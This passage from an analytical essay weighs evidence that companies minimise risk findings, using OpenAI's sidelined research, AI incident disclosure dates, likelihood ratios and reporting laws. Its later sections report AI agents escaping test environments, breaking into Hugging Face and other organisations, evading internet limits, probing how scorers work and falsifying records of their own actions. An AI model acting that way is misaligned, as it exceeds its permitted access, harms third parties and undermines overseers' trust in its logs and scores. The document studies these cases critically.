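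If OpenAI was short of resources for anything unrelated to ChatGPT, economic studies should have suffered whatever they were likely to find, but if it was avoiding bad news, the unwelcome studies should have suffered most. Friedlander's claim that the economics team had expanded makes a shortage there less likely, although he was defending the company when he said so. Cunningham may have had both reasons for leaving.

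### Reports of sidelined projects

In the spring of 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun made more specific claims in the *New York Times*. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a blog post published three days later, summarises her report. Several anonymous sources told Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined research projects on five subjects:

- the environmental effects of AI
- the difference between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
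- the difference between its use in cities and in the countryside
- how ChatGPT influences people's choice of career
- long-run economic forecasts

Sun's sources described a rule that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution. Lehane spoke to Sun on the record and gave a milder account, saying that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". According to Saunders, Lehane did not deny that the company had given some kinds of research a lower priority.

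That rule only superficially resembles keeping a security flaw secret until someone has repaired it, which stops attackers from using the details. Nobody can use an estimate of job losses to cause more of them. Governments, workers and outside economists might also find solutions that OpenAI would not think of, but only if they know about the problem.

Saunders goes further than the evidence when he calls this suppression. He infers that OpenAI had produced long-run forecasts and decided not to publish them, but "killed or sidelined" could also describe projects that never produced any. He accepts that nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found, and that there are reasonable objections to forecasting the long-run effects of a technology only a few years old. Lehane's comparison with applied physics also fits some of the five better than others. Forecasts decades ahead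 might count as theoretical, but measuring how much electricity and water a company uses is applied research.

Still, all five subjects are politically awkward for OpenAI. If the company had only wanted more practical research, we would expect it to have dropped some flattering projects too. The sources named none, though people with a grievance would be unlikely to mention them. Like the antidepressant articles, then, the claims leave out the total from which their examples were drawn. A list of every project the team proposed, with the date and reason for each one that was ended, would do much to settle the question.

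Some evidence favors OpenAI. Its later report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, promises to share data widely and warns against "understating long-run impact" as well as exaggerating immediate disruption. The company also brings in outside economists part-time and says, on its page about these collaborations, that they lead their own work. That could make it much harder to suppress a result, if their contracts let them publish without the company's permission. Dong was also an outside researcher, but her contract with the maker of Synthroid did not let her publish without the company's permission.

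Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which has voluntarily published some unflattering findings. In one study, users regretted handing personal decisions to its model Claude. In another, junior engineers who used its coding tool were not much faster and understood their own work less well. He adds that Anthropic's reputation depends partly on publishing bad news, so these papers may also serve its interests. They show that Anthropic releases some unwelcome results, but not what share, because publishing two out of two would look the same from outside as publishing two out of twenty.

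### Disclosure dates for four incidents in 2026

AI developers also have to decide when to tell people about accidents. In 2026, several of their models broke out of tests or training and reached other organisations' systems. Delays in disclosing such incidents are easier to judge than delays in publishing research, because there is a definite event and often a victim who needs to know about it.

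The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, and September reports by the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India on OpenAI's pause in training.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's full report on 26 August |
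| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September |

The time a developer takes to discover an event shows how well it monitors its models. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier. The delay reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring, but it was not concealment, because OpenAI did not yet know about its agents' probable role.

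The time between discovery and public disclosure is more relevant to honesty, though investigation and repair can account for some of it. OpenAI published its full report 37 days after it identified its agents. Independent investigators published their findings on the same day, and such work takes time. OpenAI's part in the attack was also public before the report, so not all 37 days should count as silence.

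The most informative delay is between the developer's discovery of a break-in and its notice to the people affected. An organisation whose systems a model has entered needs to know quickly so that it can change its passwords, look for damage and close the security gap. The usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply, because telling the organisation privately doesn't help attackers, and the developer can say that it suspects a break-in and is still investigating. A developer that waits weeks to do this is probably protecting itself.

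At least three months passed between the earliest break-in and Anthropic's public announcement, but that gap alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was slow to disclose it. That depends on when its staff discovered the break-in and when they told the three organisations, and those dates are missing. If staff noticed it in April, told nobody and announced it at the end of July, this would be a serious case of late publication. If they discovered it in old records in late July and told the three organisations the same day, they acted quickly once they knew.

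The dates for the government websites are vaguer still, since "summer" could mean anything from a few weeks to more than three months before the disclosure. By contrast, OpenAI disclosed the incident of 20 September within five days, so there is little reason for suspicion about that one. But a developer usually learns of such incidents before anyone else and chooses which of them to report. Unless the victim notices, as Hugging Face did, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents went unreported.

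## How strongly the signs count, alone and together

Honest organisations sometimes show the same signs as minimizers. Publicly funded HIV researchers were slow to publish disappointing trials, and most of the trials Goldacre and colleagues checked had undeclared changes to their outcomes. How much a sign should raise a reader's suspicion therefore depends on how many times more common it is among minimizers than among honest reporters, a number called its likelihood ratio.

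### A worked example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains how likelihood ratios can help to weigh evidence in a trial. Only a minority of legal scholars favour this approach, but the arithmetic shows what a sign can and cannot do. It works with odds, so a 10 per cent chance becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after seeing the sign = likelihood ratio × odds before seeing it

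In this example with invented numbers, a thousand companies each publish a risk report, and 100 of the reports minimize the risks. Caveats attached only to unwelcome results appear in 60 per cent of the minimizing reports and 20 per cent of the honest ones, a ratio of 3. Finding such caveats in a report therefore raises the odds that it is minimizing from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25 per cent. Half of the minimizing reports and 25 per cent of the honest ones are published late, a ratio of 2. If a report shows both signs and the signs are independent, the odds become 6:9, or 40 per cent.

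| | Minimized | Honest | Share minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Reports with uneven caveats | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Reports with uneven caveats that also came out late | 30 | 45 | 40% |

Even a report with both signs is more likely to be honest than minimized, because honest reports were so much more common to begin with. Only 20 per cent of honest reports have uneven caveats, but that doesn't mean a report with them has an 80 per cent chance of being minimized. Inferring that it does is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the encyclopedia's example, blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5 per cent of unrelated people would match too. If there was a 1 per cent chance beforehand that the blood was his, the match raises it to about 17 per cent, whereas the fallacy would give 95 per cent.

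The starting figure matters a great deal. The first sign would raise an estimate of 1 per cent to only 3 per cent, but it would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to 75 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the company. If honest and minimizing companies are equally likely to let lawyers edit their reports, that sign has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind, however suspicious it looks.

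### When two signs count as one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that honest companies with uneven caveats are no more likely to publish late than other honest companies, and the same is true among minimizers. Suppose instead that slow internal reviewers cause both signs, so that all 240 reports with uneven caveats also come out late. Sixty of them are minimized, so the chance that a report with both signs is minimized stays at 25 per cent.

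The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If the first films a passer-by who merely looks like the defendant, the second probably will too, so its recording adds little.

Most pairs of signs probably overlap only in part. If, among reports with uneven caveats, 60 per cent of the minimized ones and 50 per cent of the honest ones came out late, then 36 minimized and 90 honest reports would have both signs. Coming out late would then raise the chance that a report was minimized only from 25 to 29 per cent.

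Treating overlapping signs as independent can do damage. After a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964, a jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins partly because a mathematician had multiplied the probabilities of six features, including a beard (1 in 10) and a moustache (1 in 4), to reach 1 in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Men with beards may well have moustaches too, and nobody had reliably estimated the individual probabilities.

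In the ENHANCE trial, the sponsors blamed poor ultrasound measurements for both the late results and the attempt to change the outcome measure. If that explanation was true, both signs had the same cause, and a critic who multiplied their likelihood ratios would count one problem twice.

Some pairs of signs are stronger evidence than multiplying their separate strengths would suggest. A company's scientists might write uneven caveats because they sincerely doubt an unwelcome result, but an internal memo showing that they accepted the result would rule out that explanation. Few honest companies would show both signs, even if many show one or the other.

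### Why the real ratios are mostly unknown

Calculating a sign's likelihood ratio requires knowing how often minimizers show it and how often honest organisations do. Research on manufactured doubt mostly supplies only the first figure, because it concentrates on known offenders. *The science of spin*, for example, found five tactics common to all its cases. If a tenth of honest organisations also use one of these tactics, its likelihood ratio is about 10. If nine-tenths do, the ratio is about 1.1, and seeing the tactic should raise the estimated probability of minimization from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent.

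Even the frequency for minimizers is probably too high. Organisations get caught partly because they left incriminating memos or made clumsy changes, and those that hid things better never enter the sample.

Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test on people who are not typical of those who will take it. *Diagnostic accuracy of OCTA and OCT for myopic choroidal neovascularisation*, a review of eye scans, notes that studies comparing selected cases with selected controls overestimate accuracy. One remedy is to recruit patients consecutively as they arrive. The equivalent for risk reports would be to examine every report a regulator received in a given year, instead of only the notorious ones.

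A better study would start with companies that had to open their files in a lawsuit, including some whose files showed nothing wrong. Researchers would match each minimized report with an honest one on a similar hazard from about the same date, then remove the companies' names so that coders could not go easier on companies they trust. One group of coders would list the caveats without seeing the results, and another would judge which results were unwelcome. The study would give a ratio for each sign, and counting the reports with two signs would show how much the signs overlap.

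The closest studies classify reports by who paid for them, not by what their authors believed. Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, paired reviews that pooled trials of the same two drugs for the same disease and were published within two years of each other. Some came from Cochrane, a network that bars industry funding for its reviews. All seven industry-supported reviews that reached a conclusion recommended the experimental drug without reservations. None of the Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated effects were similar on average.

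This is half of the first sign, a missing caveat on a welcome result. Seven out of seven reviews against none would make the ratio infinite, but seven is far too few to support that. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, a less closely matched comparison by the same group, found that 40 per cent of industry-supported reviews recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio is about 1.8, which would raise a 10 per cent suspicion to 17 per cent.

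The ratio for actual minimizers may be higher, because many authors with industry money are honest. Suppose half of those with industry money are honest and leave out reservations as often as authors without it. The other half would then have to leave them out 58 per cent of the time to bring the average to 40 per cent, a ratio of 2.6.

Sorting by sponsor can also put reports in the wrong group. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* describes five reviews of artificially sweetened drinks that drew favourable conclusions from unfavourable results. Authors with financial conflicts of interest wrote all five, but industry sponsored none.

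Fewer studies use blind coding than matching. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* compared 50 matched reviews, but reports that the people extracting the information knew who had funded each one. A second reviewer checked their work, which is weaker protection against bias than blinding.

### How often ordinary papers state their limitations

Part of the missing figure comes from *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, in which ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) examined 300 ordinary papers from 30 medical journals. Eighty-one (27 per cent) mentioned no limitations. The rest typically mentioned three, and only 16 papers mentioned one in the abstract, the part people are most likely to read.

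If these authors were honest, a report with no limitations should not cause much alarm. Even if every minimizer with good news left them out, the likelihood ratio would be at most 3.7, enough to raise a 10 per cent suspicion to 29 per cent. Of the 219 papers that did mention limitations, 183 (84 per cent) did not temper their conclusions accordingly. Listing weaknesses and then ignoring them is therefore normal, with a ratio of at most about 1.2. Both limits are approximate because some of these authors may have been minimizing.

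These figures also depend on how researchers count limitations. Ioannidis earlier reported that only 17 per cent of papers mentioned any, but ter Riet and colleagues think his automated search missed many. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, the plan for a newer survey, lists ten forms of these statements, some of which never use the word "limitation". If Ioannidis's figure were right, a report that mentions no limitations would have a ratio of at most 1.2 instead of 3.7.

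Authors who leave out limitations may be trying to get published rather than to please a sponsor. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, suggest that many authors weigh "utter honesty" against the risk of being unable to publish.

Sponsors may still have some influence. ter Riet and colleagues found that industry-supported papers stated 0.65 fewer limitations on average than other papers, after adjusting for factors such as study type and journal. Industry-supported papers also used fewer hedging words, such as "may" and "suggest". The researchers do not claim to know why, and they did not measure how often authors qualify bad news but not good news. A reader would need that base rate to judge how much uneven caveats should count.

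### Honest scientists who understate alarming results

Honest people may be especially likely to show the signs when they have found something frightening. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for mild ones. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose 3.3 mm a year. In its 2007 report, the IPCC published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres for sea-level rise by 2100, but did not try to forecast how the flow of the polar ice sheets might speed up. Several scientists soon produced higher estimates, some as high as two metres.

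These scientists had no product to protect. Brysse and colleagues attribute the scientists' caution to fear of attack and a professional culture that values restraint. They describe similar resistance to the idea that a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs, a question in which no industry had a stake.

An outsider could still find signs of minimization in the climate case. By this account, the scientists examined alarming results harder than mild ones. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, also said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. If he was right, their private and public statements differed. His explanation was that people stop believing those who cry wolf too often. Taken literally, this fits the definition of strategic minimization, since the scientists would have been protecting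 their own credibility. But Brysse and colleagues mostly describe a bias that scientists do not intend.

A 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, questions the argument and attributes the examples to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. That preference explains the ice-sheet example well, because the available models could not reliably simulate the relevant changes. The evidence for a general bias is also limited. Brysse and colleagues rely on a few comparisons, and the IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

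Either explanation would make uneven caveats in a risk report weaker evidence of strategic minimization, because both describe honest people who understated a risk. If such habits meant that 40 per cent of honest reports had uneven caveats, instead of 20 per cent as in the invented example, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. Finding uneven caveats would then raise a 10 per cent suspicion to only 14 per cent.

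### How minimizers can avoid the signs

A company that knows what critics look for can attach the same long list of limitations to every report. This passes the swap test because good and bad results get the same caveats. It does the company little harm if customers skip the caveats on good news while its lobbyists quote the ones on bad news. Readers can still object that the caveats are out of proportion, since a list that never changes cannot reflect the weaknesses of a particular study.

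Managers can also discuss unwelcome results only in person, so that no memo contradicts the public statement. Or they can fix the analysis in advance but make the study too small to detect harm. If the pesticide company had surveyed 50 sprayers and 50 other people, it could have expected about three cases of tremor among the sprayers and one or two among the others, a difference that no standard test could distinguish from chance. It could have registered this plan, followed it exactly and published on time.

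The simplest method is to do no study. The company then has no result to qualify, delay or reanalyse, and it can truthfully say it knows of no evidence of harm.

These methods have drawbacks, so some minimizers will go on showing the signs. People who cannot write things down make more mistakes, and a company that has never studied a hazard will struggle to convince a regulator that its product is safe. But the ratios should still fall as the signs become better known, because minimizers have more reason than honest companies to change their habits. In the invented example, if only 20 per cent of minimizers had uneven caveats, the same share as among honest companies, the sign would not help tell the two apart.

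### When a missing sign is reassuring

If finding a sign raises suspicion, looking for it and not finding it must lower suspicion. In the invented example, 40 minimized reports and 720 honest ones have no uneven caveats, so a reader who checks a report and finds none should lower the estimated chance that it is minimized from 10 per cent to about 5. A critic who takes both uneven and even caveats as proof of minimization is no longer learning from the evidence.

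The absence of a sign is reassuring only if the reader would have seen the sign if it were there. Suppose that internal statements contradict public ones at 60 per cent of minimizing companies and 20 per cent of honest ones, but that outsiders see the files of only one company in ten. A reader who has heard of no contradiction at a company, and does not know whether anyone has seen its files, should lower a 10 per cent suspicion only to about 9.6 per cent. If the reader knows that nobody has seen them, the suspicion should not change. Similarly, hearing of no missing studies is not reassuring when nobody keeps a register of studies.

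Unseen evidence can also favour the accused. A British jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reconstruction puts the probability of her guilt at about 70 per cent, based on the incriminating evidence from the trial. Evidence emerged later that the first child had a disease, and including it lowers the probability to less than 0.5 per cent.

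Some legal scholars think courts should lower the probability of liability when the evidence is one-sided or incomplete. That is fair when the accuser could have gathered more evidence, but less fair when the accused company controls the files, because it would then benefit from withholding them. However, honest companies also withhold files to protect trade secrets or their customers' privacy, so refusing to share them is only weak evidence against a company.

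### The costs of the two mistakes

Critics face inductive risk too, since they can accuse an honest company or miss a guilty one. On one account of legal proof in the encyclopedia, a court should convict only if the odds of guilt are greater than the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The court then needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of guilt if a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and more than 50 per cent sure if the two are equally bad.

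By either standard, the two signs in the invented example do not justify an accusation. Raising the probability of minimization from 10 to 90 per cent would take a combined ratio of 81, or four independent signs with a ratio of 3 each. A closer look needs much less evidence. If missing a real case is nine times as bad as checking an honest report needlessly, a closer look is justified at any probability above 10 per cent, so one sign is enough.

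A false accusation can harm the public as well as the accused. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Their science was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of raising a false alarm for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman then said there would be no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". NASA's critics had accused it of exaggerating, but a company accused of minimizing could easily react the same way.

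The most open companies are the easiest to accuse, because they give critics more text in which to find an uneven caveat. If critics make an accusation over every sign, companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less.

Yet missing a case of minimization can do much more damage than making a false accusation. If the pesticide accounts for the whole difference in the survey, about 300 of every 10,000 people who spray it have a tremor they would not otherwise have had. The critics' silence harms these people, whereas a false accusation harms the company first.

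How cautious critics should be depends partly on whether companies have to publish. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can stop reporting, so critics have good reason to ask for a missing figure before they accuse anyone. Critics can be less cautious when the law requires the reports, although a company that feels unfairly treated can still make its reports vaguer.

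## What outsiders can check in AI developers' reporting

A sign is useful to outsiders only if they can see the record where it would appear. AI developers publish some of these records and keep others private, and some were never made.

| Sign | Record an outsider needs | Does it exist for AI developers? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats attached only to unwelcome results | Several reports by the same developer, with the methods and limits of each test | Yes for the largest developers, but often with little detail on methods | Anyone |
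| Internal statements that differ from public ones | Dated memos, test logs and staff estimates | Yes, inside the company | Staff, invited investigators, and sometimes courts and regulators |
| Analysis choices changed after the results are known | A dated plan that fixes the tests, the main result and the threshold for concern | In part: some developers set thresholds in advance, but full public plans are rare | Mostly staff |
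| Late or missing publication | A list of every test begun and a log of incidents | No public list of tests; companies keep their own logs | Staff, and regulators for some incidents |

Anyone with an internet connection can look for uneven caveats, but finding the other three signs depends largely on what a developer chooses to show.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

Turner and colleagues could identify the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of the trials, the analysis planned for each one and the full results. No public body has all three for AI models. If a developer tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons in four ways and describes three of them in its system card, readers have no list that shows the fourth. They also can't tell whether the developer chose its main measure before or after seeing the scores.

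An AI register could be limited to the tests that will decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The developer would have to name those tests in advance, along with the version of the model it will test. A developer could reasonably object that a register of every test would be unworkable, because engineers may run thousands of quick tests while training a single model, whereas a drug trial takes years. The FDA doesn't ask drug companies to register every experiment, only the trials they intend to use to support an application.

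### What STREAM requires

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to say what a system card should contain. It covers only one kind of test, sets of questions or tasks about chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is meant to measure
- how people built and graded the test
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities
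- how the model scored
- how human experts, or other models, scored
- what the developer concluded

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a full point. For example, a developer earns half a point for giving a margin of error, and the other half for also stating how many times it ran the test. All the information has to be in the system card, so that readers don't have to assemble it from other documents. A developer can withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement about them.

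STREAM would be most useful for detecting changed analyses, because it asks what the developer registered in advance. It also asks for results under different test conditions, which makes it harder to publish only the most convenient ones. It asks about disagreements among staff, which could reveal a gap between internal and public views, but only if the company answers candidly. It also asks how long staff had to consider the results before release, which McCaslin and colleagues note has sometimes been only days or even hours.

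The standard is weakest at detecting unpublished tests, because graders start with the tests in the system card and won't notice one that the developer left out. One of the standard's own model answers cites "unreported internal testing" as important evidence. Withholding the details may be unavoidable when they are dangerous, but readers then have to trust the developer's account of what the testing showed.

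### What STREAM found in three reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would have proved the conclusions wrong.

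Results varied both within and between reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. But Google gave margins of error on a virology test where the other two did not.

One of Google's omissions made its results look much less alarming. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the virology test, but readers can judge the danger much better from it than from Google's.

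All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing it was useful. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people score most of the tests separately and sending their assessments to the companies for comment. Their sample was small, is now old, and came from companies that were already among the most open. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

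Failing the seven criteria that nobody met is poor evidence against any one developer. Leaving out example questions is more suspicious if a developer does it only for tests with alarming results.

### What Evaluation Cards found

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, took a broader approach. Instead of asking developers to fill in another form, they built a database that collects published test results automatically. It is a different project from EvalCards, the reporting template from Dhar and colleagues. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 102,000 results, and it shows readers four things about them:

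- whether the published settings are enough for someone to rerun the test
- how completely the benchmark is documented
- whether the developer or someone else reported the result
- whether results from different sources or set-ups agree

At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers, was missing for 96.5 per cent of the model and measure combinations. On 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The field for a link to a plan registered in advance was empty throughout the database.

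Some of these gaps may exist because the database draws on shared collections of results and on leaderboards, which may omit a setting that a developer mentions on page 90 of a system card. The figures are better evidence of how hard the settings are to find than of how often developers conceal them.

For 98.2 per cent of the pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases (52 per cent). Honest testers can differ this much by chance. If two testers each ask a model 100 fresh questions, and the model gets 80 per cent of such questions right on average, their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. The threshold is not adjusted for chance, and the testers may also have used different settings.

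The Evaluation Cards database could help expose selective reporting on public benchmarks. If a developer reported a benchmark for its last three models but not for its newest one, a reader could see the gap and look for an independent result. The database would help much less with private tests for dangerous abilities, because nobody outside the company can supply the missing score.

### Complete paperwork and weak tests

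A developer could satisfy every item on a checklist and still have tested its model badly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", and they warn readers not to use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Ghosh and colleagues similarly say that their measure of completeness assesses "adequacy not rigor".

OpenAI's report on o3 shows how a disclosed method can still mislead. OpenAI stated that it used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older model o1 scored 59 per cent, which suggested that o3 was no more capable of helping with laboratory work. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. The single-answer version had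 probably become too easy to separate them. There is no reason to suspect that OpenAI chose it to hide the difference, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

A developer could deliberately make a model look less capable and still report the test accurately. It could give the model five minutes and no tools for a virology task that takes an expert a day, then record its failure and document every detail correctly. A regulator who only checked that the report was complete would be satisfied, but a virologist would probably object to the test. Full reporting is still valuable because it makes such flaws visible, but it works only if someone with the right expertise reads the report and preferably repeats the test.

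Many developers provide far less. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card (a short description of the model), and about three-quarters had some information specifically about safety. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any test. Such a warning applies to nearly every language model, so readers learn nothing from it about the particular model. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

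### What the law lets outsiders see

Outsiders usually get internal evidence from lawsuits, leaks, former employees, regulators or investigators the company has invited in. Lawsuits produced the documents on Project Mercury, but only years after the study. New AI laws could reveal some evidence sooner, though mostly to officials.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety policies. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

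A statement is exempt only if it meets both conditions, so a company would not be protected if its scientists had talked themselves into sincerely believing an unreasonable conclusion. This makes the law easier to apply than a ban on lying, because the state could win by showing that a reassurance was unreasonable, without proving what anyone believed.

The law is narrow in other ways. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Misleading claims about jobs or ordinary benchmark scores fall outside it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, but private groups can draw attention to a developer's statements by making public accusations. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking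 the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own policy required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the policy.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These reports are the closest thing in California to a regulator's file, but they are confidential, and the public will get only anonymised summaries. The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out many lesser incidents.

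The European Union's AI Act gives officials wider access. According to Dhar and colleagues, it requires evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers have applied since August 2026. The Commission could use them to discover tests missing from a system card, but it generally has to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never learn what it found.

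The EU and California laws apply their main duties only to very large models. Chae and colleagues put the training thresholds at 10²⁵ computing operations for the EU and 10²⁶ for California. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. These could especially help when developers leave test results unpublished, provided that auditors can see every relevant test, not just the published ones.

Employees can tell officials where to look. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law would probably not protect an economist who reported suspicions that a company was holding back research on job losses, or a safety researcher who went straight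 to a newspaper.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rare case in which readers can compare a developer's account of an incident with one by outsiders. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

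The accounts agree on the main events. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. To succeed on the test, agents running on these models got out of their test environment, exchanged messages through a channel nobody had intended them to use, and broke into Hugging Face.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Both reports rely on OpenAI's records. OpenAI also drew on the investigators' work for its own report and commented on their report before publication. METR says the investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance and were not asked to confirm its claims.

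| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From the first warning signs in May to the plans for preventing a repeat | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Scale | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Motive | Agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks | Agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers |

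OpenAI focuses on what happened to the computer systems, while the investigators focus on how the agents behaved. Their accounts of the agents' motive can both be true, since the agents might have first looked for solutions and then become more interested in the scorer. The difference matters to anyone who reads test results, because an agent that steals answers spoils one test, while agents that learn to fool scorers could make many scores unreliable.

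One of the investigators' three main findings is that the agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI's introduction does not mention this, and describes the agents' actions as "unintended" and "a byproduct" of trying to solve the test. Someone who read only that introduction would be less worried than someone who had read the investigators' opening pages.

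However, OpenAI's shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses stronger language, describing the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A company trying to minimize the incident would more likely have put the milder words in the summary, which more people will read.

OpenAI is most candid about the warnings it had before the attack. Its report says that around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet, which they should not have been able to access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for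 incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

OpenAI made these damaging admissions about a period that the investigators hardly examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives a wider official scope, starting on 26 June, but says that nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The events of May were out of scope.

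OpenAI's choice of words is easier to criticise. The company writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Axios's wording fits OpenAI's own chronology better, because staff saw at the time that agents were reaching the internet without permission, though they may have needed hindsight to realise where it would lead.

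OpenAI also reassures readers that the models were running without the safeguards in its public products, and that the main one was a prototype it did not intend to release. Both points are relevant, but the second doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of safeguards is a reason to discount only bad behaviour, but the broader caveat that tests differ from real use applies to good behaviour too. Readers can check whether OpenAI mentions that caveat the next time a model behaves well in a similar test.

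### How independent the investigators were

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

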